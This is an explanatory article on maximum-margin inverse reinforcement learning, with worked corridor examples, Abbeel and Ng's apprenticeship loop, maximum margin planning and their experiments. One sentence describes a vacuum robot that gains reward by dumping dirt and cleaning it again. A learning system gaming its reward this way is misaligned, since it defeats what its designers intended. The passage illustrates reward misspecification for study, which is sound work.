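# Maximum-margin inverse reinforcement learning and tasks whose reward changes with phase, cycle or context

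## Learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function, which gives each situation a numerical score, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that earns the highest total reward. In IRL, a person demonstrates a task, such as driving a car or flying a model helicopter, and an algorithm searches for a reward function that scores the demonstration highly. Maximum-margin IRL, one of the oldest families of methods, chooses the reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour outscores every alternative by the largest possible margin.

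Maximum-margin methods usually assume a single reward that stays fixed for the whole task and depends only on the current situation. Many ordinary tasks do not seem to fit this assumption. For example, a walker's legs switch roles at every step, and a courier who has already collected a parcel no longer needs to go to the shelf. Whether a fixed reward can still account for such behaviour depends on how the methods model a task.

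### States, actions and value

The usual model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a decision-maker who acts again and again in an uncertain world. It consists of:

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in
- a set of actions
- transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state
- a distribution over starting states
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1
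- a reward function R, which attaches a number to each state (or to each state and action)

"Markov" means that the next state depends on the current state and action alone, however the agent got there.

For example, suppose a robot moves along a corridor of three cells, with a shelf at the left end and a door at the right. The cells are the states. The actions are left, right and stay, and each always works. The robot starts at the shelf. It earns a reward of 1 for each time step at the door and 0 elsewhere. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

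A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing an action in each state, either outright or by a weighted coin toss. Its value is the total reward the agent can expect from following it, with later rewards shrunk by the discount:

V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

The states the agent passes through are s₀, s₁ and so on, and E is the average over chance. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that a smaller γ gives more weight to immediate rewards, and that at γ = 0 only the present reward counts. A γ below 1 also keeps the infinite sum finite if the rewards are bounded.

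In the corridor, a robot that goes right from the shelf and then stays at the door arrives at step 2 and earns 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1, while a robot that never leaves the shelf earns nothing. By the Bellman equation, the value of a state under a given policy is the reward there plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives the door a value of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the middle cell 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the shelf 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which matches the sum above.

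A stationary policy chooses an action from the current state alone, by the same rule at every time step. "In the middle cell, go right" is stationary. A robot that shuttles between shelf and door does not follow a stationary policy if its state is just its position, because in the middle cell it goes right or left depending on where it came from. Stationary policies matter because they are enough for optimal behavior in an ordinary MDP. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard result that, with an infinite horizon and with rewards and transitions that do not change over time, some fixed function from states to actions achieves the highest possible value.

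### Why learn a reward at all

In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem as determining the reward function an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment, including its own body. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) restates this for an MDP with the reward missing, where the problem is to find the reward that best explains a set of trajectories (sequences of states and actions) from an expert. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes only that the expert is trying to maximise some reward, possibly without success.

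A more direct way to use demonstrations is to copy them. Behaviour cloning fits a policy by supervised learning, with each recorded state as the input and the expert's action as the correct output. It needs no reward and, as Rawat and Rust point out, no assumption that the expert acts optimally. Cloning may well be enough to predict what the same person will do next week on the same roads.

A cloned policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose somebody parks a cart between the middle cell and the door, and the only way round is a side passage that starts at the shelf. The cloned policy still sends the robot right, as the expert went, and leaves it pushing against the cart. A robot with the reward "1 at the door" and a map of the new layout can plan again and take the side passage. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025)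 makes a similar comparison. Its cloned policy copies the expert wherever the expert has been and picks actions at random everywhere else, and in a new environment it can produce behaviour with no sensible purpose.

Russell's argument for learning rewards, as Arora and Doshi report it, is that even a small change in the environment, such as more noise in the effects of actions, can make a policy useless, while the reward carries over unchanged. Abbeel and Ng go further and say that reinforcement learning is founded on the presupposition that the reward is the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Their example is highway driving, where replaying an expert's trajectory cannot work because the traffic is different every time.

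The alternative to inferring a reward is to write one by hand, which is difficult. Abbeel and Ng note that a driver trades off, among other things, following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. They can drive, but do not believe they could write down the weights. In practice, engineers adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. Mistakes in the reward can lead to unwanted behaviour. For example, a vacuum robot that earns reward for each act of cleaning up dirt does best by dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again.

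IRL has since worked at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is a route-preference model for Google Maps, which has 360 million parameters and was fitted to 110 million trips. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

For a while IRL also looked like a route to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. In the early and middle 2010s the most impressive systems were reinforcement learners such as AlphaGo, which could maximise a score very well but had no usable model of human preferences. One simple plan was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, perhaps the internet, to recover a reward that represents human values, and then train an AI to maximise that reward. Researchers knew at the time that this was naive, because people do not act optimally, and their behaviour alone is not enough to separate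 what they want from their systematic mistakes. In 2016 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answered some of the objections with cooperative IRL, in which a human who knows the reward acts alongside a robot that does not, so the human can choose actions that teach the robot about it. Such schemes proved hard to apply to large models. By 2022 the standard practice was a cruder one, in which developers fitted a reward model to people's stated preferences and trained a neural network against it, with no human acting alongside and no explicit account of the human's own uncertainty.

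### Why behaviour leaves the reward open

Inferring a reward from demonstrations is difficult even when the expert acts optimally, the environment is fully known and the demonstrations are unlimited. If the reward is zero in every state, every policy has value zero, so every policy is optimal, including the expert's. The zero reward is therefore consistent with any behaviour, and an algorithm that only requires a reward under which the expert is optimal may return it and be formally correct. A constant reward of 5 in every state has the same problem, since every policy then has value 5/(1 − γ).

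IRL is ill-posed, meaning that the data do not determine a unique reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell characterised the full set of rewards for which a given policy is optimal. They identified the size of that set, which they called degeneracy, as a key issue in every version of the problem. To address it, they suggested preferring rewards that distinguish the expert's policy from inferior ones as clearly as possible, and maximum-margin methods developed from this idea.

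Throwing out the constant rewards does not finish the job. Doubling every reward changes no decision, which is harmless. Other ambiguities are less so. In the corridor, consider two candidates:

| Candidate | Shelf | Middle | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Second | ½ | 0 | 1 |

Under both rewards, the best policy from every cell is to go to the door and stay there, as the expert did. (Under the second, staying at the shelf is worth 5 and leaving for the door is worth 8.6.) So no number of demonstrations with the door unlocked could distinguish the two rewards. But if the door is locked, a robot with the first reward waits in the middle cell, while a robot with the second goes back to the shelf.

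The claim that rewards transfer needs a serious qualification. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) write in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a reward can transfer "in principle". The qualification matters because, when an expert chooses with a known degree of randomness, demonstrations in one environment determine only some components of the reward. Which ones depends on that environment's dynamics, and the rest don't affect the expert's behaviour there. Earlier work showed that demonstrations under as few as two sufficiently different dynamics can resolve this ambiguity. In the corridor, this would mean also watching the expert with the door locked. Villin and colleagues' algorithm chooses the environments in which to request demonstrations, and it learned equally transferable rewards with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods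 they compared it with.

Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) took a related approach, in which an agent acts for a human over a sequence of tasks and receives a demonstration whenever its choice is worse than the human expected. In transport research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* that a reward can reproduce the routes people take today without credibly predicting what they will do after a new toll or a road closure.

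### Features and feature expectations

A reward could in theory assign a separate number to every state. For a car, whose states include the position and speed of everything nearby, that is hopeless, so most classical methods describe each state by a short list of features. A feature is a number computed from the state: 1 if the car is in the middle lane and 0 if not, or 1 if it has just hit something. Write φ(s) for the list of k features in state s and w for a list of k weights. The linear reward is then

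R(s) = w·φ(s)

where the dot means "multiply each feature by its weight and add up". Abbeel and Ng scale the features to lie between 0 and 1 and cap the total size of the weights at 1, so that no reward exceeds 1 in size. The learner knows φ and has to find w.

The linear form pays off at once. Put it into the definition of value, and the weights, which do not change from step to step, come out of the sum:

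V(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ) ]

= w · E[ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ] = w·μ(π)

The vector μ(π) holds the policy's feature expectations, which are the expected discounted totals of each feature under the policy. Because μ(π) does not depend on the reward weights w, one can compute it once and then find the policy's value under any candidate reward by taking the dot product of w and μ(π).

The corridor has one feature per cell, equal to 1 when the robot is in that cell. The policy that heads for the door spends step 0 at the shelf, step 1 in the middle and every later step at the door, so μ(π) = (1, 0.9, 8.1). The original reward has weights (0, 0, 1) and gives the value 8.1, as before. With weights (½, 0, 1), the value is 8.6.

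The learner cannot inspect the expert's policy, so Abbeel and Ng estimate the expert's feature expectations by summing the discounted features along each recorded trajectory and averaging these sums over the trajectories. Their method uses only these k averages to learn about the expert. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every possible w, even if their behavior looks very different.

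### Global rewards and tasks that change

The weights w have no time index in the second line of the derivation. This assumes a global reward, in which one reward function with one set of weights applies at every moment of the task and in every context, even though the features change as the agent moves.

Everyday descriptions of tasks often suggest that the reward changes during the task. Walking is a periodic task, meaning that the same sequence of stages repeats. While the left foot bears the weight, the right leg should swing forward, and then the roles reverse. Fetching a parcel from a shelf and delivering it to a door is a phased task, which divides into stretches, called phases, each with its own reward weights. The robot is rewarded for being near the shelf until it has the parcel, and then for being near the door.

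In a context-dependent task, the weights vary with the agent's circumstances, which need not come in any fixed order. Driving before and after a merge is an example. Arora and Doshi describe a car on an entry ramp that has to join a congested freeway, and sketch a hand-written reward for merging. An action earns +1 if it reduces the difference in speed between the merging car and the car beside it, and −1 if it increases that difference. Both values apply only within a set distance of the junction. Once the car is in its lane, the driver goes back to caring about following distance and a reasonable speed.

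## How maximum-margin methods choose a reward

Whether one fixed set of reward weights can handle a merge or a walking gait depends on how the algorithm uses a demonstration. Later maximum-margin methods build on three algorithms published between 2000 and 2006. Ng and Russell's linear program compares single actions in each state. Abbeel and Ng's iterative algorithm compares whole policies through their feature expectations. Maximum margin planning (MMP) compares whole routes and requires a wider margin over routes that differ more from the demonstration.

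### Ng and Russell's linear program

The first method in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* applies when the learner knows the expert's entire policy, including the action the expert would take in states that no demonstration reaches. The margin is how much better the expert's action is than the next best action.

The method begins with a condition for the expert's policy to be optimal, which Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, derive in a few lines. Let r be the list of rewards, one per state, and v the list of values under the expert's policy. The matrix P holds the transition probabilities when the agent acts as the expert does, and Pₐ holds them when it takes some other action a. The Bellman equation, written for all states at once, is

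v = r + γPv

and solving it for v gives

v = (I − γP)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. (The inverse always exists, because γ is below 1.) The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action, in any state, leads to better next states on average. That means Pv ≥ Pₐv for every other action a, or, after substituting for v,

(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹ r ≥ 0

The learner knows everything on the left except r. So the condition is just a list of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards.

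In the three-cell corridor, where the expert walks from the shelf to the door and stays there, the list is short. Write S, M and D for the rewards at the shelf, the middle cell and the door, and treat a move into a wall as staying put. The expert's values are 10D at the door, M + 9D in the middle and S + 0.9M + 8.1D at the shelf. The inequalities then boil down to two:

M ≤ D

S ≤ 0.1M + 0.9D

The first condition requires staying at the door to be at least as good as leaving it, and the second requires leaving the shelf to be at least as good as staying there. A constant reward satisfies both with equality because it makes all policies equally good.

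To choose among the rewards that pass, Ng and Russell add up the gaps over all states and subtract a penalty for large rewards:

maximise Σₛ [gap between the expert's action and the second-best action in s] − λ Σₛ |r(s)|

subject to the inequalities above and to a cap on the size of each reward. Without the cap the problem would have no solution, since doubling every reward doubles every gap. Zhu and colleagues point out that the choice of cap hardly matters, because it rescales the answer without changing which states have a non-zero reward. The penalty matters more. A penalty on absolute values tends to push many rewards to exactly zero, so a larger λ gives a simpler reward.

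Adding one variable per state to represent the gap turns this into a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints, so standard software can quickly find an optimal solution. Zhu and colleagues wrote it in about thirty lines of Python and tested it on a 16 by 16 grid where one move in ten goes in a random direction. It ran in 1.65 seconds, and the optimal policy under the recovered reward matched the true one in 94 per cent of states. The constraints make the expert's action optimal in every state, so in the other 6 per cent another action presumably ties with it.

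One can solve the corridor by hand. The gaps add up to 2.9D − 1.9M − S, and with a cap of 1 the answer depends on λ as follows:

| Penalty λ | Shelf | Middle | Door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1 and 1.9 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Between 1.9 and 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Above 2.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third row is the robot's true reward, partly by luck. If the true reward had been the earlier alternative of ½, 0 and 1, the expert would have behaved identically and the program would have returned the same row. The margin and the penalty favor clear-cut, simple rewards, but they add no evidence about what the expert wanted.

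The last row is the zero reward again. Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a threshold for λ above which the program returns zero everywhere, and they suggest searching for a λ just below it to get the simplest nonzero reward.

In some problems, no reward gives a positive gap, whatever the penalty. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat each inequality as a vector and ask whether a plane through the origin can have all the vectors strictly on one side. If so, there are infinitely many rewards under which the expert's policy is the only optimal one. If every candidate plane touches at least one vector, the expert's policy can at best tie with some alternative. Then the smallest error in the estimated transition probabilities can change whether a separating plane exists, and no finite amount of data settles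 the question. Even when a separating plane exists, the amount of data in their guarantee grows with 1/β², where β is the smallest gap that the best reward achieves, so halving β quadruples the data.

The task itself can also close the gap. Zhu and colleagues warn that an expert pursuing a series of subgoals may take conflicting actions. No single reward, except a useless one, then makes all these actions optimal, and the program is likely to return zero.

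Two further methods in Ng and Russell's paper relax the assumptions of a small state space and a fully known policy. The first handles continuous state spaces, where the inequalities can't all be written down. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) summarise the method as checking the inequalities only at a sample of states, writing the reward as a weighted sum of features, and penalising violated inequalities, since there may be no weights that satisfy them all. The other method works from recorded trajectories. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes a loop that starts with a random policy, finds weights under which the expert outscores every policy so far, computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the pool and repeats. The Brown slides call this version not very practical but an important first step. Abbeel and Ng later developed it into an algorithm with guarantees.

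### Abbeel and Ng's loop

Abbeel and Ng want a policy that performs as well as the expert, and the reward is a means to it. They look for a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. The identity V(π) = w·μ(π) shows why this is enough. For any weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1,

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w·μ(π) − w·μ_E|

= |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)|

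≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

≤ 1 · ε

where ‖ ‖ is ordinary length. The third line uses the fact that a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. The argument holds for every w at once, including the true one, so the learner can do nearly as well as the expert by the expert's own standards without finding out what they are.

The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
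2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, that give the expert the largest lead over the closest rival found so far. In symbols, maximise t subject to w·μ_E ≥ w·μ(πⱼ) + t for every policy πⱼ in the pool.
3. If the lead t is no more than ε, stop.
4. Solve the MDP with reward w·φ(s), which gives a new policy.
5. Compute the new policy's feature expectations, add it to the pool, and go back to step 2.

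The margin is the lead t. Step 2 is a quadratic program rather than a linear one because the limit on w applies to its length, which involves squares. A support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. Here, one group is the expert's feature expectations and the other is those of the learner's policies.

In the corridor example with one feature per cell, μ_E = (1, 0.9, 8.1). If the first policy is to stay at the shelf, its feature expectations are (10, 0, 0). The best weights point from these towards the expert's and are about (−0.74, 0.07, 0.67). Under these weights, the optimal behaviour is to go to the door and stay there. That matches the expert exactly, so the lead falls to zero and the algorithm stops after one round.

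The learned behaviour is perfect, but the weights are wrong. The shelf gets its large negative weight only because the arbitrary first policy spent all its time there, not because the expert dislikes it. If the first policy had been to walk to the middle cell and stay, the weights would have been about (0, −0.71, 0.71), penalising the middle cell instead. Abbeel and Ng say that their algorithm need not recover the true reward and that their guarantees depend only on matching feature expectations. Those guarantees therefore don't cover using the weights from such a run in a new building.

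#### Picking or mixing the policies

When the loop stops, it leaves a pool of policies. For every possible w, at least one of them performs within ε of the expert, but which one depends on the true w, which remains unknown. The designer can either inspect the policies and pick an acceptable one, or mix them. For the mixture, a second quadratic program finds the weights that bring the weighted average of the pool's feature expectations closest to μ_E. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy at random, using these weights as probabilities, and follows it to the end. With k features, a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is enough.

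Because the agent draws only once, the mixture can behave very differently from the expert. Suppose the expert in the corridor waits at the shelf for six time steps, perhaps for a parcel, and then walks to the door. Its feature expectations are about (5.22, 0.48, 4.30). Another robot chooses at random at the start. With probability 0.53 (which is 0.9⁶) it leaves for the door at once, and with probability 0.47 it stays at the shelf for ever and delivers nothing. This robot has exactly the same feature expectations as the expert, so by the identity above it is just as good under every linear reward on these features.

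Some designers may object to the coin and want one stationary policy. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, proved that there always is one with the same value. Let xⱼ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that policy j takes action a in state s, and pⱼ the probability of drawing policy j. The equivalent stationary policy takes action a in state s with probability

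Σⱼ pⱼ xⱼ(s, a) ÷ Σ_b Σⱼ pⱼ xⱼ(s, b)

where b runs over all the actions. In the example, this gives a robot that leaves the shelf with a probability of about 10 per cent at every time step. So there are now three behaviours (wait six steps and go, toss a coin once, leave at random) that the method cannot tell apart, because the discounted totals carry no record of when things happened.

#### The projection variant

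Abbeel and Ng also give a version that needs no quadratic program. It keeps a running point, which starts at the first policy's feature expectations. In each round, the method moves this point to the place nearest μ_E on the line from the point to the newest policy's feature expectations. The next weights are μ_E minus the running point, and t is the distance from the running point to μ_E.

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, recognised this as a method that Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimising a convex function over a region. Here the region is the set of feature expectations that mixtures of policies can achieve. It has too many corners to list, but the method only needs the best corner in a given direction, and finding that corner is the same as solving the MDP for one reward. Adding "away steps", which take weight off policies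 that turned out not to help, can speed up Frank and Wolfe's method. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The version with away steps also converged faster in experiments on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator.

#### The two theorems

Abbeel and Ng's first theorem limits the number of rounds. With k features, both versions of the algorithm stop after at most

O( k / ((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ)ε) ) )

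rounds. The proof is geometric. The new policy is optimal for the direction that points from the best mixture so far to the expert, so it reaches at least as far in that direction as the expert does. Moving towards it therefore brings the mixture closer, and while the distance is still above ε, each round multiplies it by at most √k / √(k + (1 − γ)²ε²). The distance can't have been more than √k/(1 − γ) to begin with, and counting how many such shrinkages it takes to get down to ε gives the bound. Zahavy and colleagues' analysis removes the logarithm.

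The second theorem concerns m, the number of recorded trajectories from which the learner estimates μ_E. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy is worth no less than the expert's minus ε, under the true reward, if

m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

This follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its true mean. Half of ε allows for error in the estimate and the other half for stopping the loop early. The number of states appears in neither theorem. Their bounds depend mainly on the number of features and the horizon, since (1 − γ)² shrinks quickly as γ approaches 1.

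Both results assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features. If a weighted sum only approximates the true reward, the learner's extra shortfall is at most proportional to the largest approximation error in any state. This bound is reassuring when the errors are small, but it guarantees little when the expert's reward depends on something the features omit.

### The weights as a classifier

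Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, instead interprets the weights as a classifier in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control. In each round, the SVM produces a rule that distinguishes the expert from every policy the learner has tried, and reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the rule classifies as the expert. Abbeel and Ng call this rule a reward function. Christiano thinks both names are reasonable but mostly uses "classifier", which has fewer unwanted associations.

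The corridor example fits this reading well. A weight of −0.74 on the shelf makes little sense as a statement of what the expert wants, but it is a perfectly good way to tell the expert from a robot that never leaves the shelf. Zahavy and colleagues' formulation points the same way. They write the whole problem as

max over policies, min over w, of [ w·μ(π) − w·μ_E ]

so that w is always the set of weights under which the learner looks worst next to the expert. The weights are a record of the learner's remaining mistakes. Once the learner has none left, there is nothing for them to record.

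Christiano illustrates how this can go wrong with a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star but the learner cannot. The classifier may learn the rule "if it collects a star, it's a human". A learner trained on that rule tries to collect stars and may end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human. Abbeel and Ng's theory rules this out by assuming that the learner can optimise any linear reward as well as the expert can, but that assumption often fails on a real robot. Christiano proposes that the human check which behaviour the classifier uses to identify them, stop doing it where the goal allows, and demonstrate again.

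He also argues that the framework can never outperform the expert because it imitates, and that it reproduces "every linearly measurable quirk" of the demonstration. This is true of exact matching, since equal feature expectations mean equal value, but not of every method in the family. Syed and colleagues describe a variant in which the designer already knows the sign of each weight, for example that collisions are bad. The learner can then look for the policy that maximizes the smallest improvement over the expert across all features. If the expert is poor, this policy can be much better.

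### What the experiments found

Abbeel and Ng first tested the loop on a 128 by 128 grid, divided into 64 square regions with one feature each. Moves failed 30 per cent of the time and sent the agent in a random direction. Each region had a one in ten chance of a positive reward, so most had zero reward. When the algorithm knew the expert's feature expectations exactly, both versions closed most of the distance to the expert within 30 rounds, with the projection version slightly ahead.

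They then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the loop with three simple ways of copying the expert. One was a cloned policy that moved at random in places the demonstrations did not cover. The other two learned a fixed rule for each region, either the expert's most frequent action or a random draw in proportion to the expert's choices. The loop came close to the expert's performance with far fewer trajectories than the cloned policy needed. The two region-based rules never came close, because no fixed rule per region can express a good route. Telling the algorithm in advance which regions had rewards further reduced the number of demonstrations it needed.

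The comparison favors the loop in two ways. The loop used a planner and the exact dynamics of the grid, while the copying methods used neither. Its score was also the value of the best policy in its pool, and identifying that policy requires the true reward. A user without the true reward would have to pick a policy by eye or mix the policies. The result still holds, because a compact reward is easier to estimate than an action for each of 16,384 cells.

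The second experiment used a driving simulator. The learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and can steer into any of three lanes or drive off the road on either side. There were 15 features: five for the car's lateral position and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane. One of the two authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

- nice: avoid collisions above all, and prefer lanes further to the right
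- nasty: hit as many cars as possible
- right lane nice: keep to the right lane, but leave the road to avoid hitting cars there
- right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but come back to hit cars in the right lane
- middle lane: stay in the middle and ignore everyone, and so crash into every car there

For each style the algorithm ran for 30 rounds, and the researchers then chose a policy from the pool by inspection. They judged that it reproduced the style every time. The figures for the first two styles show how closely. They give the teacher's feature expectations, those of the chosen policy, and the weights that produced it:

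| | Collision | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off-road right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: teacher | 0.0000 | 0.1325 | 0.2033 | 0.5983 | 0.0658 |
| Nice: learned | 0.0001 | 0.0904 | 0.2287 | 0.6041 | 0.0764 |
| Nice: weight | −0.0767 | 0.0077 | 0.0078 | 0.0318 | −0.0035 |
| Nasty: teacher | 0.1167 | 0.0633 | 0.4667 | 0.4700 | 0.0000 |
| Nasty: learned | 0.1332 | 0.1045 | 0.3196 | 0.5759 | 0.0000 |
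| Nasty: weight | 0.2340 | 0.0092 | 0.0487 | 0.0576 | −0.0056 |

The nice driver is a good match. The nasty one hits slightly more cars than its teacher did, but it divides its time between lanes differently. The teacher split the time almost evenly between the middle and right lanes, while the learned policy spends 32 per cent in the middle and 58 per cent on the right. A likely reason is that the weight on collisions is much larger than the weights on lanes, so the car goes wherever there is something to hit. The mismatch is consistent with the theorems, which guarantee a close match for the mixture of policies but not for a single policy picked by eye. Being "able to mimic the style" was therefore a looser standard than the theory's. Nobody wrote down a true reward for these styles, so nobody can check the learned weights against one. Abbeel and Ng say only that the weights generally make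 intuitive sense.

The choice of driving styles also matters for tasks whose reward changes, because none of the five drivers changes priorities partway through the two minutes. One fixed reward explains even the "right lane nice" driver, who leaves the road to avoid a collision and then comes back. The features include the distance to the nearest car, so the reward can favour the right lane while giving more weight to avoiding collisions.

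### Maximum margin planning

The third method came out of mobile robotics. A robot crossing rough country typically has one program that detects trees, slopes and buildings and another that plans the lowest-cost path across a map of costs. Engineers often set the cost of a tree or a slope by hand. *Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) learns those costs from example paths.

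Ratliff and colleagues train on several maps, each with its own start, goal and demonstrated path. Here yᵢ is the demonstrated path on map i, y is any other path on the same map, and f(y) gives the total of each feature along y. The method also needs a loss L(y, yᵢ), which measures how far y departs from the demonstration. The simplest choice is the number of cells on y that the teacher did not visit. They got somewhat better results from a smoothed version, which gives nearby paths a smaller loss.

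MMP then requires the demonstrated path to beat every other path by at least that path's loss:

w·f(yᵢ) + ζᵢ ≥ max over y of [ w·f(y) + L(y, yᵢ) ]

A path that cuts one corner has to score only slightly worse than the demonstration, while a path through the middle of a lake has to score much worse. The slack ζᵢ ("zeta") allows violations at a price, because a human demonstrator is rarely perfect and the features may not explain every turn. The method minimises

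½‖w‖² + (C/n) Σᵢ βᵢζᵢ

where n is the number of maps, C sets the price of violations, and βᵢ stops long paths from counting for more than short ones. Minimising the size of w for a fixed margin has the same effect as maximising the margin for a fixed size of w.

The loss also discourages the zero reward. If w is zero, every path scores zero, so the demonstration falls short of its required lead by the full loss of the most deviant path. The zero reward is still allowed, but its penalty is high compared with that of any better set of weights.

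#### From constraints to a training loop

At the best solution, each slack is exactly as large as it has to be. One can therefore put the constraint into the objective and drop ζ:

c(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ { max over y of [ w·f(y) + L(y, yᵢ) ] − w·f(yᵢ) } + (λ/2)‖w‖²

with λ now setting the price of large weights. This is the hinge form, after the hinge loss in SVMs. The expression in curly brackets is zero once the demonstration wins by the full margin, and grows in proportion to the shortfall otherwise. (Ratliff and colleagues also allow a squared version, which they used in their experiments.)

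The function c is convex, so it has no false minima, but it has kinks where the best competing path changes from one to another, and ordinary gradients do not exist there. The subgradient method gets round this by using, at a kink, the slope of any one of the pieces that meet. In the unsquared version, one step of training is:

1. On each map, add the loss to the current rewards and run the planner. This gives y*ᵢ, the path that most threatens the demonstration.
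2. Compute g = λw + (1/n) Σᵢ βᵢ [ f(y*ᵢ) − f(yᵢ) ].
3. Replace w by w − αg, where α is a small step size.

The update lowers the reward for features that occur more in the planner's path than in the teacher's, and raises it for features that occur more in the teacher's path.

For example, suppose the teacher follows a road for six cells, and a shortcut over grass would take four. Road and grass both have a weight of −1, so the road scores −6 and the shortcut −4. The teacher visited none of the four grass cells, so the shortcut's loss is 4 and its total with the loss is 0, which is higher than the road's −6. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, the subgradient is −6 for road and +4 for grass, and a step of 0.1 against it changes the weights to −0.4 and −1.4. The road now scores −2.4 and the shortcut −5.6. A planner would already take the road, but the shortcut's total with the loss is −1.6,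 still higher than the road's score, so the required margin isn't met and training continues. The next step changes the weights to +0.2 and −1.8.

The +0.2 is a problem because if driving on the road earns a reward, the best plan is to drive in circles and never arrive. The usual planner for such maps is A*, a search algorithm that finds the lowest-cost path quickly by using an optimistic estimate of the remaining cost. It requires every step to have a positive cost, which Ratliff and colleagues enforce after each update. If all the features are non-negative, they can set any positive weight to zero. Alternatively, they can constrain the reward of each state and action.

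This requirement limits what an MMP reward can express when A* is the planner. Every part of the map has a positive cost, so no part attracts the robot. The robot moves only because someone has given the planner a goal, which comes with the map and is not part of the learned reward. If the robot had to visit a shelf and then a door, someone would need to supply those goals in the right order.

One could also write MMP as a single quadratic program, with constraints for every state and action on every map. Solving it is at least as hard as solving a full MDP by linear programming, and the maps of interest are often too large for a general-purpose solver even to store. The subgradient loop avoids this because it only calls the planner. With a small constant step size, it quickly approaches the best weights but then hovers around them, while steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t let it reach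 them more slowly. The loop also works when maps arrive one at a time and the teacher corrects each attempt. If some set of weights satisfies every margin, the total loss over n maps grows no faster than roughly √(n log n), so the average loss per map goes to zero.

#### How it did on real terrain

In the first test, MMP needed only one example path on a satellite image to learn a map of costs. When the example kept to the road, the learned costs made the planner follow roads in a region MMP had not seen. An example that kept to the trees produced costs that led the planner to hidden routes. A second test used laser measurements from a helicopter, and the learned paths mostly stayed on roads and avoided buildings and grass, as the teacher's had.

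Ratliff and colleagues compared MMP with two alternatives. The first was a classifier that predicted the teacher's next move. It was right 70 to 85 per cent of the time but still produced poor paths. This is plausible because, even at 85 per cent accuracy, the chance of getting twenty moves in a row right would be only about 4 per cent if errors were independent. The second was to label regions by hand as low, medium or high cost and fit a cost function to the labels. The labeller knew how the planner worked and had seen the costs that MMP learned. The resulting maps looked right, but the planner did significantly worse with them.

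#### Imitation or inference?

Ratliff and colleagues aim to copy the teacher's output and are agnostic about whether any real reward lies behind it. They regard feature matching as a stricter requirement, because a policy that matches the expert's feature expectations is nearly as good as the expert under every linear reward. MMP needs only one set of weights that makes the planner choose the right paths. Syed and colleagues instead describe MMP as a way to learn the true reward, assuming the expert is close to optimal.

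The mathematics fits the first description, since the objective contains no true reward and the loss measures only distance from the demonstrated path. But training produces only the weights, which people then use on new maps. The weights work there only if they capture something about the teacher's preferences that holds beyond the training paths. So in practice, MMP depends more on its learned reward than Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does, because that algorithm produces a finished policy for one environment.

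### Assumptions the three methods share

- **One set of weights.** The same rewards apply at every time step and, in MMP, on every map.
- **No memory in the reward.** What the agent did earlier matters only if the state records it.
- **Features from the designer.** The learner finds weights but does not invent features. Ng and Russell's first method seems to escape this by giving every state its own reward, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a state.
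- **A usable model of the environment.** Ng and Russell's linear program needs the transition probabilities. The other two methods have to find the best policy or path again and again, for whatever weights the last round produced.
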